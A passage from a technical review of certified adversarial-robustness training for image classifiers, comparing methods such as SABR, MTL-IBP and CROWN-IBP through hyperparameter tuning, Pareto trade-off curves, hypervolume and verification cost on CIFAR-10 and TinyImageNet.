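The 2026 network may also not test the same idea as the original method. SABR's small box was meant to cover a damaging part of the allowed inputs. With an enlarged attack radius, the box can lie entirely outside the allowed inputs, and at τ = 0.002 it is almost a single point. De Palma and colleagues similarly found that SABR did well on CIFAR-10 even though its small box could lie well outside the test region. They concluded that SABR works because it can move smoothly between the adversarial and verified losses, not because it picks out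 the right part of the allowed inputs.

### Claims across data sets

Researchers often use several data sets to show where a method works well, but published results can disagree about this. In CTBench, SABR leads CROWN-IBP by 6.5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and trails it by 1.2 points on TinyImageNet, which might suggest that SABR performs poorly on larger images or with 200 classes. Kaulen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, with SABR leading by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.7 on TinyImageNet.

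To see what went wrong, define a method's shortfall as the gap between its reported accuracy and the best accuracy it could reach with ideal settings. Then

reported lead = lead with ideal settings − (SABR's shortfall − CROWN-IBP's shortfall)

Nobody knows the ideal settings, but Kaulen and colleagues' highest certified accuracies can stand in for them. On that basis, the shortfalls in CTBench, in points, are:

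| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 0.88 | 7.90 |
| CROWN-IBP | 3.83 | 0.06 |

From CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet, SABR's lead falls by 7.7 points in CTBench but rises by 3.1 points with the better settings. The 10.8-point difference comes from how well each group's settings suited each method and data set, and it is more than three times the change that remains after better tuning. The shortfalls are only estimates, because the code and seeds also differ and the radius changes with the data set. But they are large enough to show that the pattern in CTBench is weak evidence of how SABR responds to the data.

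Inherited values cause this problem when they suit some methods better than others. Mao and colleagues started SABR on each data set from the τ that the original paper used for it. The original value was nearly good enough on CIFAR-10 but not on TinyImageNet. The MTL-IBP search didn't depend on old values, because it covered three values of α on every data set.

Using the same value for every method doesn't solve the problem either. De Palma and colleagues also tested their losses on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. To limit computation, they ran branch and bound only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05, and they used 0.05 for all three losses. Exp-IBP certified 13.30% of images, MTL-IBP 12.13% and CC-IBP 11.87%. On TinyImageNet, where they had tuned each α separately, the three methods were within 0.3 points of each other. The same α is a weaker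 penalty in Exp-IBP than in MTL-IBP, so Exp-IBP's lead on ImageNet doesn't show that it handles large numbers of classes better. De Palma and colleagues say that restricting α skewed the result in Exp-IBP's favour, and they expect smaller coefficients to give better trade-offs.

A researcher who wants to make a claim about data sets therefore has to tune every method on every data set with comparable effort. Carrying all settings over unchanged can show only that one method's settings transfer better than another's, which is useful to know but doesn't show which method is better on the new data.

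### Whether one result per method is enough

The first of two reasonable arguments for reporting a single result is that producing more takes a lot of computing time. Using one graphics processor, Mao and colleagues needed about 10 hours to train their MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and about 75 hours to certify it. At that rate, training and certifying ten networks along a trade-off curve would take about five weeks for one method on one task.

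This is a good argument against certifying every network in a large search, but a weaker one against reporting more than one network from a search that has already happened, because those networks are already trained. Certification is also fast on TinyImageNet, where Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network took about 42 hours to train and only 1.4 hours to certify. Certifying ten networks would take less time than training one more. They did publish trade-off curves for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, but only in an appendix and only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which is among the slowest tasks to certify.

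The other argument is that a single result is enough if everyone agrees on what to maximise. Mao and colleagues say they want the highest certified accuracy and see any gain in natural accuracy as a bonus. Stating the criterion is much better than leaving it undisclosed, and it makes the winner well defined.

However, it doesn't protect a comparison against poor tuning. Mao and colleagues chose certified accuracy as their criterion, yet CTBench's SABR network on TinyImageNet has 7.9 points less certified accuracy than Kaulen and colleagues' network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy can't separate five of the six methods, but several of them differ clearly in natural accuracy.

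Giving certified accuracy strict priority also hides the resulting loss of natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, re-tuning CROWN-IBP raised its certified accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered its natural accuracy by 3.9. Mao and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the original network had a higher sum of the two accuracies. Someone who wanted at least 70% natural accuracy could not use the re-tuned network, which has 67.60%, and the main results include no other CROWN-IBP network to choose.

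One result per method can still be enough when the gap is large in both natural and certified accuracy. In CTBench, MTL-IBP beats IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by 11.3 points in natural accuracy and 8.4 points in certified accuracy, so every sensible criterion favours MTL-IBP. More tuning is unlikely to change that. After 300 trials, Kaulen and colleagues found no IBP setting with more than 55.99% certified accuracy, the same figure Mao and colleagues had already reached.

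## Comparing whole trade-off curves instead of single results

Researchers can avoid picking one setting per method by training each method at many settings, plotting natural against certified accuracy for every network, and comparing the resulting curves. *Adaptive Certified Training*, by Nurlanov and colleagues, used such curves to argue for a new training method. Kaulen and colleagues later based a full comparison on them, using an automated search to tune IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP across a wide range of trade-offs.

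### Dominance and hypervolume

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and strictly better on at least one. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives the same definition for any number of measures. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, consists of the networks that no other network dominates. Take two invented methods, A and B, with two networks each, in per cent:

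| Network | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80 | 40 |
| A2 | 60 | 52 |
| B1 | 74 | 46 |
| B2 | 64 | 54 |

B2 dominates A2, but no network dominates A1, B1 or B2, so these three form the joint curve. If a user values one point of certified accuracy at v points of natural accuracy, A1 scores 80 + 40v, B1 scores 74 + 46v and B2 scores 64 + 54v. Method A scores higher if v is below 1, and method B scores higher if v is above 1. A paper that omitted B1 and reported only A1 and B2 would put A ahead on the sum of the accuracies and B ahead on certified accuracy.

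Hypervolume turns a curve into a single number. With two accuracies it is an area, which covers all the accuracy pairs above a chosen reference point that at least one of the method's networks matches or beats. With the reference point at zero for both accuracies:

- A: 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.60 × (0.52 − 0.40) = 0.3920
- B: 0.74 × 0.46 + 0.64 × (0.54 − 0.46) = 0.3916

With the reference point at zero, method A is very slightly ahead. If we move the reference point to 50% natural and 30% certified accuracy, A's area is 0.042 and B's is 0.0496, so B is clearly ahead. The ranking changes because A1's extra natural accuracy counted over all 40 points of certified accuracy below it, and now counts over only 10. Choosing a reference point therefore brings back some of the preference between natural and certified accuracy that the curve was meant to avoid.

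### The search, step by step

Kaulen and colleagues run the same procedure for every method and benchmark:

1. They define the settings to search and the range of each. All methods share ten, including the learning rate, the optimiser, the L1 coefficient and the scaling of the training radius. IBP adds two more, CROWN-IBP three, and SABR and MTL-IBP four each.
2. They train ten networks with random settings and measure both accuracies.
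3. They fit a Gaussian process to each accuracy. This is a statistical model that predicts the accuracy of an untried setting and how uncertain the prediction is.
4. They train the setting with the largest expected hypervolume improvement, add the result to the data, and refit the models. They repeat this until they have 100 trials.
5. They run the whole search three times with different seeds and merge the three curves.
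6. They thin out near-duplicates and certify the remaining networks with a complete verifier.

The invented method A illustrates the fourth step. A new network with 70% natural and 47% certified accuracy would add a rectangle of 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007 to A's area. If the models assigned a 50% probability to this result and 50% to a network that A1 or A2 dominates, the expected improvement would be 0.0035. Real predictions cover a continuous range of outcomes, but the calculation follows the same principle.

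A network adds nothing if its natural or certified accuracy falls below a minimum. The minimums are 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 40% and 25% at 8/255, and 20% and 15% on TinyImageNet. Without them, the search could use many runs on networks that are accurate but almost impossible to certify.

Complete verification of 300 networks per method would take far too long, so the search uses a substitute for certified accuracy that is faster to compute. It tries IBP on each image, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN, stopping as soon as one succeeds. If the final curve has more than five networks, Kaulen and colleagues group those whose accuracies differ by less than 0.05, presumably in percentage points, and keep one at random from each group. They certify these with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN won the competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues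 (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The search is part of *CTRAIN*, a free library from RWTH Aachen University. Version 1.0.0 came out in October 2026 and covers nine certified training methods. An older version tuned for a single score. ADA-research's *sabr model wrapper* page in the library's documentation shows that the older tuner took separate weights for the natural, adversarial and certified losses, each 1 by default. A researcher who used it to avoid choosing τ by hand therefore had three other weights to choose.

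### Which methods form the joint curves

These are the two ends of each method's curve after complete verification, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Method | Most accurate network: natural | Its certified | Most certified network: natural | Its certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 | 54.29 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 | 54.13 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 | 60.03 | 79.90 | 64.49 |
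| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 | 62.82 | 79.10 | 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 | 28.33 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 | 28.72 | 49.73 | 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 | 28.68 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 | 32.55 | 51.87 | 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 | 20.79 | 31.92 | 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 | 20.71 | 30.82 | 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 | 23.13 | 40.61 | 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 | 30.45 | 39.75 | 30.67 |

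On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP are on the joint curve. Kaulen and colleagues call the two complementary, with SABR better for natural accuracy and MTL-IBP better for certified accuracy. The evidence for SABR's advantage is decent. One SABR network has 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, which is 0.4 points more natural and 1.3 points more certified accuracy than the MTL-IBP network with the highest natural accuracy. MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is only 0.12 points, well within the noise between training runs.

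CROWN-IBP isn't on that joint curve, but the new search improved it substantially. One network has 8.7 points more natural accuracy and 3.8 points more certified accuracy than the CROWN-IBP network in CTBench. Another gains 5.3 points of natural accuracy and 5.9 points of certified accuracy over the originally reported network. Plain IBP gained natural accuracy but no certified accuracy over CTBench, so the new search widened the gap between these two older methods.

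All four methods contribute to the joint curve at 8/255. IBP and CROWN-IBP are best at high natural accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP are best at high certified accuracy. The methods' best certified accuracies are within a percentage point of each other. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has been marginal since IBP training began. Results on MNIST at 0.3 look similar. One IBP network reaches 98.52% natural and 94.00% certified accuracy, one MTL-IBP network reaches 98.66% and 93.73%, and one SABR network reaches 98.77% and 93.43%. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached a ceiling on this benchmark and urge caution about small reported gains.

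The gains are largest on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP's network with the highest certified accuracy has 3.8 points higher natural accuracy and 2.9 points higher certified accuracy than the one in CTBench, and SABR improved even more, as described earlier. However, MTL-IBP's curve on this dataset consists of just two nearly identical networks, so the benchmark effectively compares a curve for SABR with a single point for MTL-IBP.

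### Which settings mattered

Kaulen and colleagues estimated hyperparameter importance with fANOVA, a method that fits a model to the finished trials. Their estimates suggest that the coefficients and radii described earlier matter, as do parts of the training schedule that most researchers had copied from older work.

During the warm-up, the network trains on the natural loss alone. Earlier work used at most one pass through the data for the warm-up, while the better MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 used four or five. During the ramp-up, the radius grows to its full value. SABR did better with a longer ramp-up on CIFAR-10 and a shorter one on TinyImageNet, so a schedule tuned on one data set could hurt on the other.

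These importance scores depend on the ranges that the researchers chose. A setting restricted to a narrow range can explain little of the variation, even if it would matter a lot over a wider one. The scores also come from a model fitted to trials that the optimiser selected, rather than from experiments that changed one setting at a time. They are a good guide to what to tune, but weaker evidence about what caused the gains.

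### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues tuned the main curves on the test images to match earlier work, though they call this practice "clearly problematic". To measure its effect, they held out a random fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, repeated the search with tuning on those images, and evaluated the results on the test set. At 2/255, the new curves were strictly worse for every method, and at 8/255 they were worse almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise.

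This conclusion may be too strong, because the networks in the two searches may not have been trained on the same amount of data. Researchers normally retrain on the full training set after choosing settings on held-out images, but Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether they did. In RWTH Aachen University's library, the example for held-out tuning tests the tuned network without retraining it. If the study did the same, the networks tuned on held-out images were trained on 40,000 images instead of 50,000, which would lower their accuracy even if tuning on test images had no effect.

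Retraining the chosen settings on all 50,000 images would distinguish between the two explanations. One trial at 2/255 took about 0.8 hours, so retraining ten networks would take about eight hours per method, plus the time to certify them.

De Palma and colleagues retrained after tuning α on held-out images. For CC-IBP at 2/255, they chose α = 0.01, the same value they had chosen using test images, so tuning on test images made no difference there. But they were choosing among only five values of one coefficient. A search over 14 settings with 300 trials is far more likely to find values that happen to suit the 10,000 test images, so at least some of the gap probably comes from tuning on them.

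*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* covers Pareto Testing, a procedure that deals with the problem by finding the trade-off curve on one part of the data and testing it on another. In certified training, researchers still tune on test images. For example, ADA-research's tutorial for the same library, *Hyperparameter Optimisation using CTRAIN*, uses the test images as the validation set.

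### One run per setting

The search trains each setting once, so a lucky run can put a mediocre setting on the curve and an unlucky one can remove a good setting. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three seeds each and averaged the results, some settings on the curve dominated others, which can't happen on a true trade-off curve.

They reply that repeating every trial would take too much compute, that the final evaluation uses images that weren't in the training data, and that they count only differences above 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed between seeds. The first point is fair. But the search used those test images to choose the settings, so they can't serve as an independent check. The threshold is also low. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about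 0.7, and two equally good settings would differ by more than 0.5 about half the time.

This matters little for CROWN-IBP's gains at 2/255 or the TinyImageNet results, which are several times larger than the noise, but it matters a lot for claims about which method is best on each part of the joint curve at 8/255.

### What the cheap verifier misses

The rank correlations between CROWN's scores and complete verification vary about as much on TinyImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues report 0.39 for SABR, 0.62 for IBP, 0.70 for CROWN-IBP and 1.0 for MTL-IBP. The MTL-IBP figure comes from only two networks, so the two rankings would agree half the time by chance. The average across all benchmarks is 0.76.

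A more serious limitation is that these correlations cover only networks that appear on a curve. Networks that scored badly under CROWN were never tested with the complete verifier, so nobody knows how many good ones the search discarded. The CROWN score can be far too low. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR at 2/255 with its published settings, CROWN certified 46.29% of images, while the original paper had reported 62.84% with complete verification. The 40% minimum also applies to the CROWN score, so a network that CROWN certified on 39% of images would be excluded, however many more branch and bound could certify.

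The search therefore favours networks that are easy to verify, which probably pushes it towards larger penalty weights. Kaulen and colleagues reply that the search still found networks that beat earlier results, so the substitute must capture the most important differences. That is a good reason to use the method, but it doesn't show that the curves are complete. The researchers also want the field to focus on networks that are easy to verify, and on that view the bias is mostly harmless.

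### Values at the limits of the range

The search covers only values of α and τ from 0.001 to 0.5. Several of the values listed earlier are at these limits, with 0.001 on TinyImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These figures are rounded, so the true values could be slightly inside the range, but being this close to a limit suggests that values outside the range may produce better networks.

On TinyImageNet, the lower limit on α may be why MTL-IBP has no networks in the region where SABR is best, since lowering α usually raises natural accuracy. Melis and colleagues varied α from 0.0005 to 0.05 on this benchmark for a related method. As α fell, natural accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Networks with α below 0.001 could therefore extend MTL-IBP's curve towards higher natural accuracy, but it isn't clear that they would beat SABR's networks.

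The upper limit is harder to justify. Kaulen and colleagues say their ranges include every value earlier researchers chose, but Mao and colleagues used τ = 0.7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.8 on MNIST at 0.3. CTBench's SABR network at 8/255 has 35.34% certified accuracy, slightly above the 34.96% that the new search reached. That gap could be noise, but the search could not test this because its range excluded τ = 0.7. Its version of MTL-IBP also leaves out the natural loss that CTBench mixes in at small radii.

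On MNIST, the search missed a good setting even without such an obvious limit. Mao and colleagues reported 98.48% natural and 93.90% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP, while the networks that Kaulen and colleagues list reach at most 97.98% and 93.25%. A shorter time limit of 300 seconds may explain some of the certified gap, but it can't affect natural accuracy. CROWN-IBP's absence from the joint MNIST curve is therefore partly due to under-tuning.

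### Varying only α

A much simpler way to draw a curve is to start from one good configuration and change only the penalty weight. Kaulen and colleagues tried this for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. They kept all of De Palma and colleagues' other settings, trained with 20 values of α from 0.000001 to 1, and compared the resulting curve with their own.

The simple curve did well against the full search, which was only competitive with it at 8/255 and better in places at 2/255. The comparison also favours the full search, because it measures certified accuracy with CROWN, which is almost exactly the score the full search had optimised. De Palma and colleagues had tuned their settings for branch and bound.

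Kaulen and colleagues reply that the simple curve depends on expert settings, which took a lot of work and computation to find, while their search needs no such settings and works on a new benchmark. This reply is strong for a new data set but weaker for CIFAR-10, where the expert settings already exist and 20 runs give most of what 300 do. The result also suggests that much of the benefit of comparing curves comes from reporting more than one weight, which needs no special optimiser. But the test covers only one method and one data set. On TinyImageNet, where the published settings were much further from the best ones, a curve drawn from them would probably look worse.

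### What it costs

Each search and each verification job ran on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. These are the hours for each method:

| Benchmark | | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | search | 96 | 318 | 227 | 237 |
| | verification | 226 | 752 | 1,590 | 1,315 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | search | 159 | 457 | 297 | 340 |
| | verification | 494 | 202 | 518 | 391 |
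| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | search | 758 | 1,568 | 1,495 | 1,577 |
| | verification | 408 | 210 | 888 | 208 |

This adds up to about 14,700 hours, or 20 months on a single processor. The MTL-IBP search on TinyImageNet alone would take 66 days. Kaulen and colleagues point out that 300 trials is close to the 250 evaluations that CTBench needed to find a single setting, but they accept that searches this long could restrict the research to groups with large computing clusters.

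Their main suggestion is to shorten the time limit for complete verification. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the 100-second limit reduced verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. This is a six- to sevenfold saving, though they describe it as more than tenfold. On TinyImageNet, the curves needed a 250-second limit, which saved about half the verification time. This does little to reduce total compute time there, because training takes up most of it.

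Cutting the number of trials would save more on TinyImageNet, but it would do more harm to the comparison. Between 50 and 100 trials per run, SABR's hypervolume on TinyImageNet grew by 9%. CROWN-IBP's hypervolume on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 grew by 6%, enough to overtake MTL-IBP. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained 2.9% in the last 25 trials, so its curve might still improve with more trials.

Other researchers can avoid some of the computation by reusing the results. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, released 145 networks from the final curves. Anyone can test these networks with a different verifier or choose among them by a different criterion without training new ones.

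### Reading the hypervolumes

Once a researcher has a curve for each method, the comparison no longer requires a penalty weight or a price for certified accuracy. Someone who wants to use a network still has to choose one, but can do it by looking at the accuracies that are actually available. Reducing the curves to hypervolumes gives up part of this advantage. These are the values after 100 trials per run, with the reference point at zero:

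| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.399 | 0.213 | 0.070 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.457 | 0.207 | 0.066 |
| SABR | 0.475 | 0.194 | 0.112 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.114 |

These values must come from the verifier that uses less compute, because the fully certified networks cover a larger area. For example, MTL-IBP's most accurate network at 2/255 alone covers 0.8154 × 0.6282 = 0.512.

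By this measure, IBP is the best method at 8/255. IBP also leads MTL-IBP, by 0.215 to 0.209, if we compute areas from the three fully certified networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for each method. But its lead depends on a single network with 62.20% natural and 28.33% certified accuracy. If we ignore the part of the area above 58.82% natural accuracy, where MTL-IBP has no network, IBP's area falls to 0.205, below MTL-IBP's 0.209. IBP's larger hypervolume therefore doesn't matter to a user who would never accept 28% certified accuracy.

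Hypervolumes from different data sets aren't comparable, because the attainable accuracy differs. Ordinary training reaches 91% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on TinyImageNet, so even if every correct prediction were certified, networks at those levels would have hypervolumes of 0.83 and 0.23. MTL-IBP's hypervolumes of 0.482 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.114 on TinyImageNet therefore don't show that it works four times better on CIFAR-10. One more point of certified accuracy also adds more to the hypervolume when natural accuracy is higher, with a gain of 0.008 at 80% and 0.004 at 40%.

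Dividing each method's hypervolume by the best method's on the same benchmark helps a little. IBP's hypervolume is then 83% of MTL-IBP's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 62% on TinyImageNet. These ratios still depend on the reference point, how far each curve extends, and the radius, which differs between the two benchmarks.

### What a curve still depends on

A method's trade-off curve depends on the search ranges, tuning budget, network and data. Kaulen and colleagues also ran the search on smaller, larger, narrower and wider networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wide version of CNN7 did very well overall, but when they merged the curves of all the architectures, a five-layer network remained on the joint curve for both MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. The best architecture can therefore depend on which trade-off the user wants.

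A curve from one data set is also weak evidence of performance on another. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested this in a different field, where networks learn tasks one after another. They tuned each method on one data set and evaluated it with the same settings on another. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to match their reported performance. Someone who can't tune on new data needs to know whether settings transfer, and the curves of Kaulen and colleagues don't show this.

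### Newer methods and later comparisons

The joint curves also depend on which methods are in them. They leave out CC-DIST, De Palma's 2026 method, and AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026. Both use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. CC-DIST makes the new network imitate the teacher's internal features, while AD-CERT makes it imitate the teacher's class probabilities. Each has one reported result per benchmark, in per cent:

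| Benchmark | CC-DIST: natural | CC-DIST: certified | AD-CERT: natural | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55 | 64.60 | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.13 | 35.52 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78 | 27.88 | 40.06 | 28.19 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, at least one of these two networks dominates every MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues list. Some of the margins are tiny, but MTL-IBP's place on the joint curve was already uncertain. On TinyImageNet, the CC-DIST network dominates two of the three listed SABR networks.

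AD-CERT does less well there. Melis and colleagues compared it mainly with CTBench and reported the highest certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. The re-tuned SABR network with 40.61% natural and 28.86% certified accuracy dominates AD-CERT's result, and the re-tuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% certified accuracy with nearly the same natural accuracy. Melis and colleagues may not have known about these results, because the two studies came out within months of each other.

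Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-DIST in their own code, using the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. At 2/255, AD-CERT then led by 5.4 points of certified accuracy, compared with 0.5 points against CC-DIST's published result. They note that α and the L1 coefficient match the original CC-DIST settings, say the main remaining difference is the teacher, and accept that more tuning could narrow the gap. A trade-off curve for each method would show how much of the 5.4-point lead depends on the chosen settings.

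For the 2026 verification competition, Kaulen proposed a benchmark of MTL-IBP networks trained with the CTRAIN library. Complete verification is a major bottleneck, according to the benchmark's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues. Faster verifiers would make it practical to certify more of the networks in a search instead of relying on CROWN to choose them.
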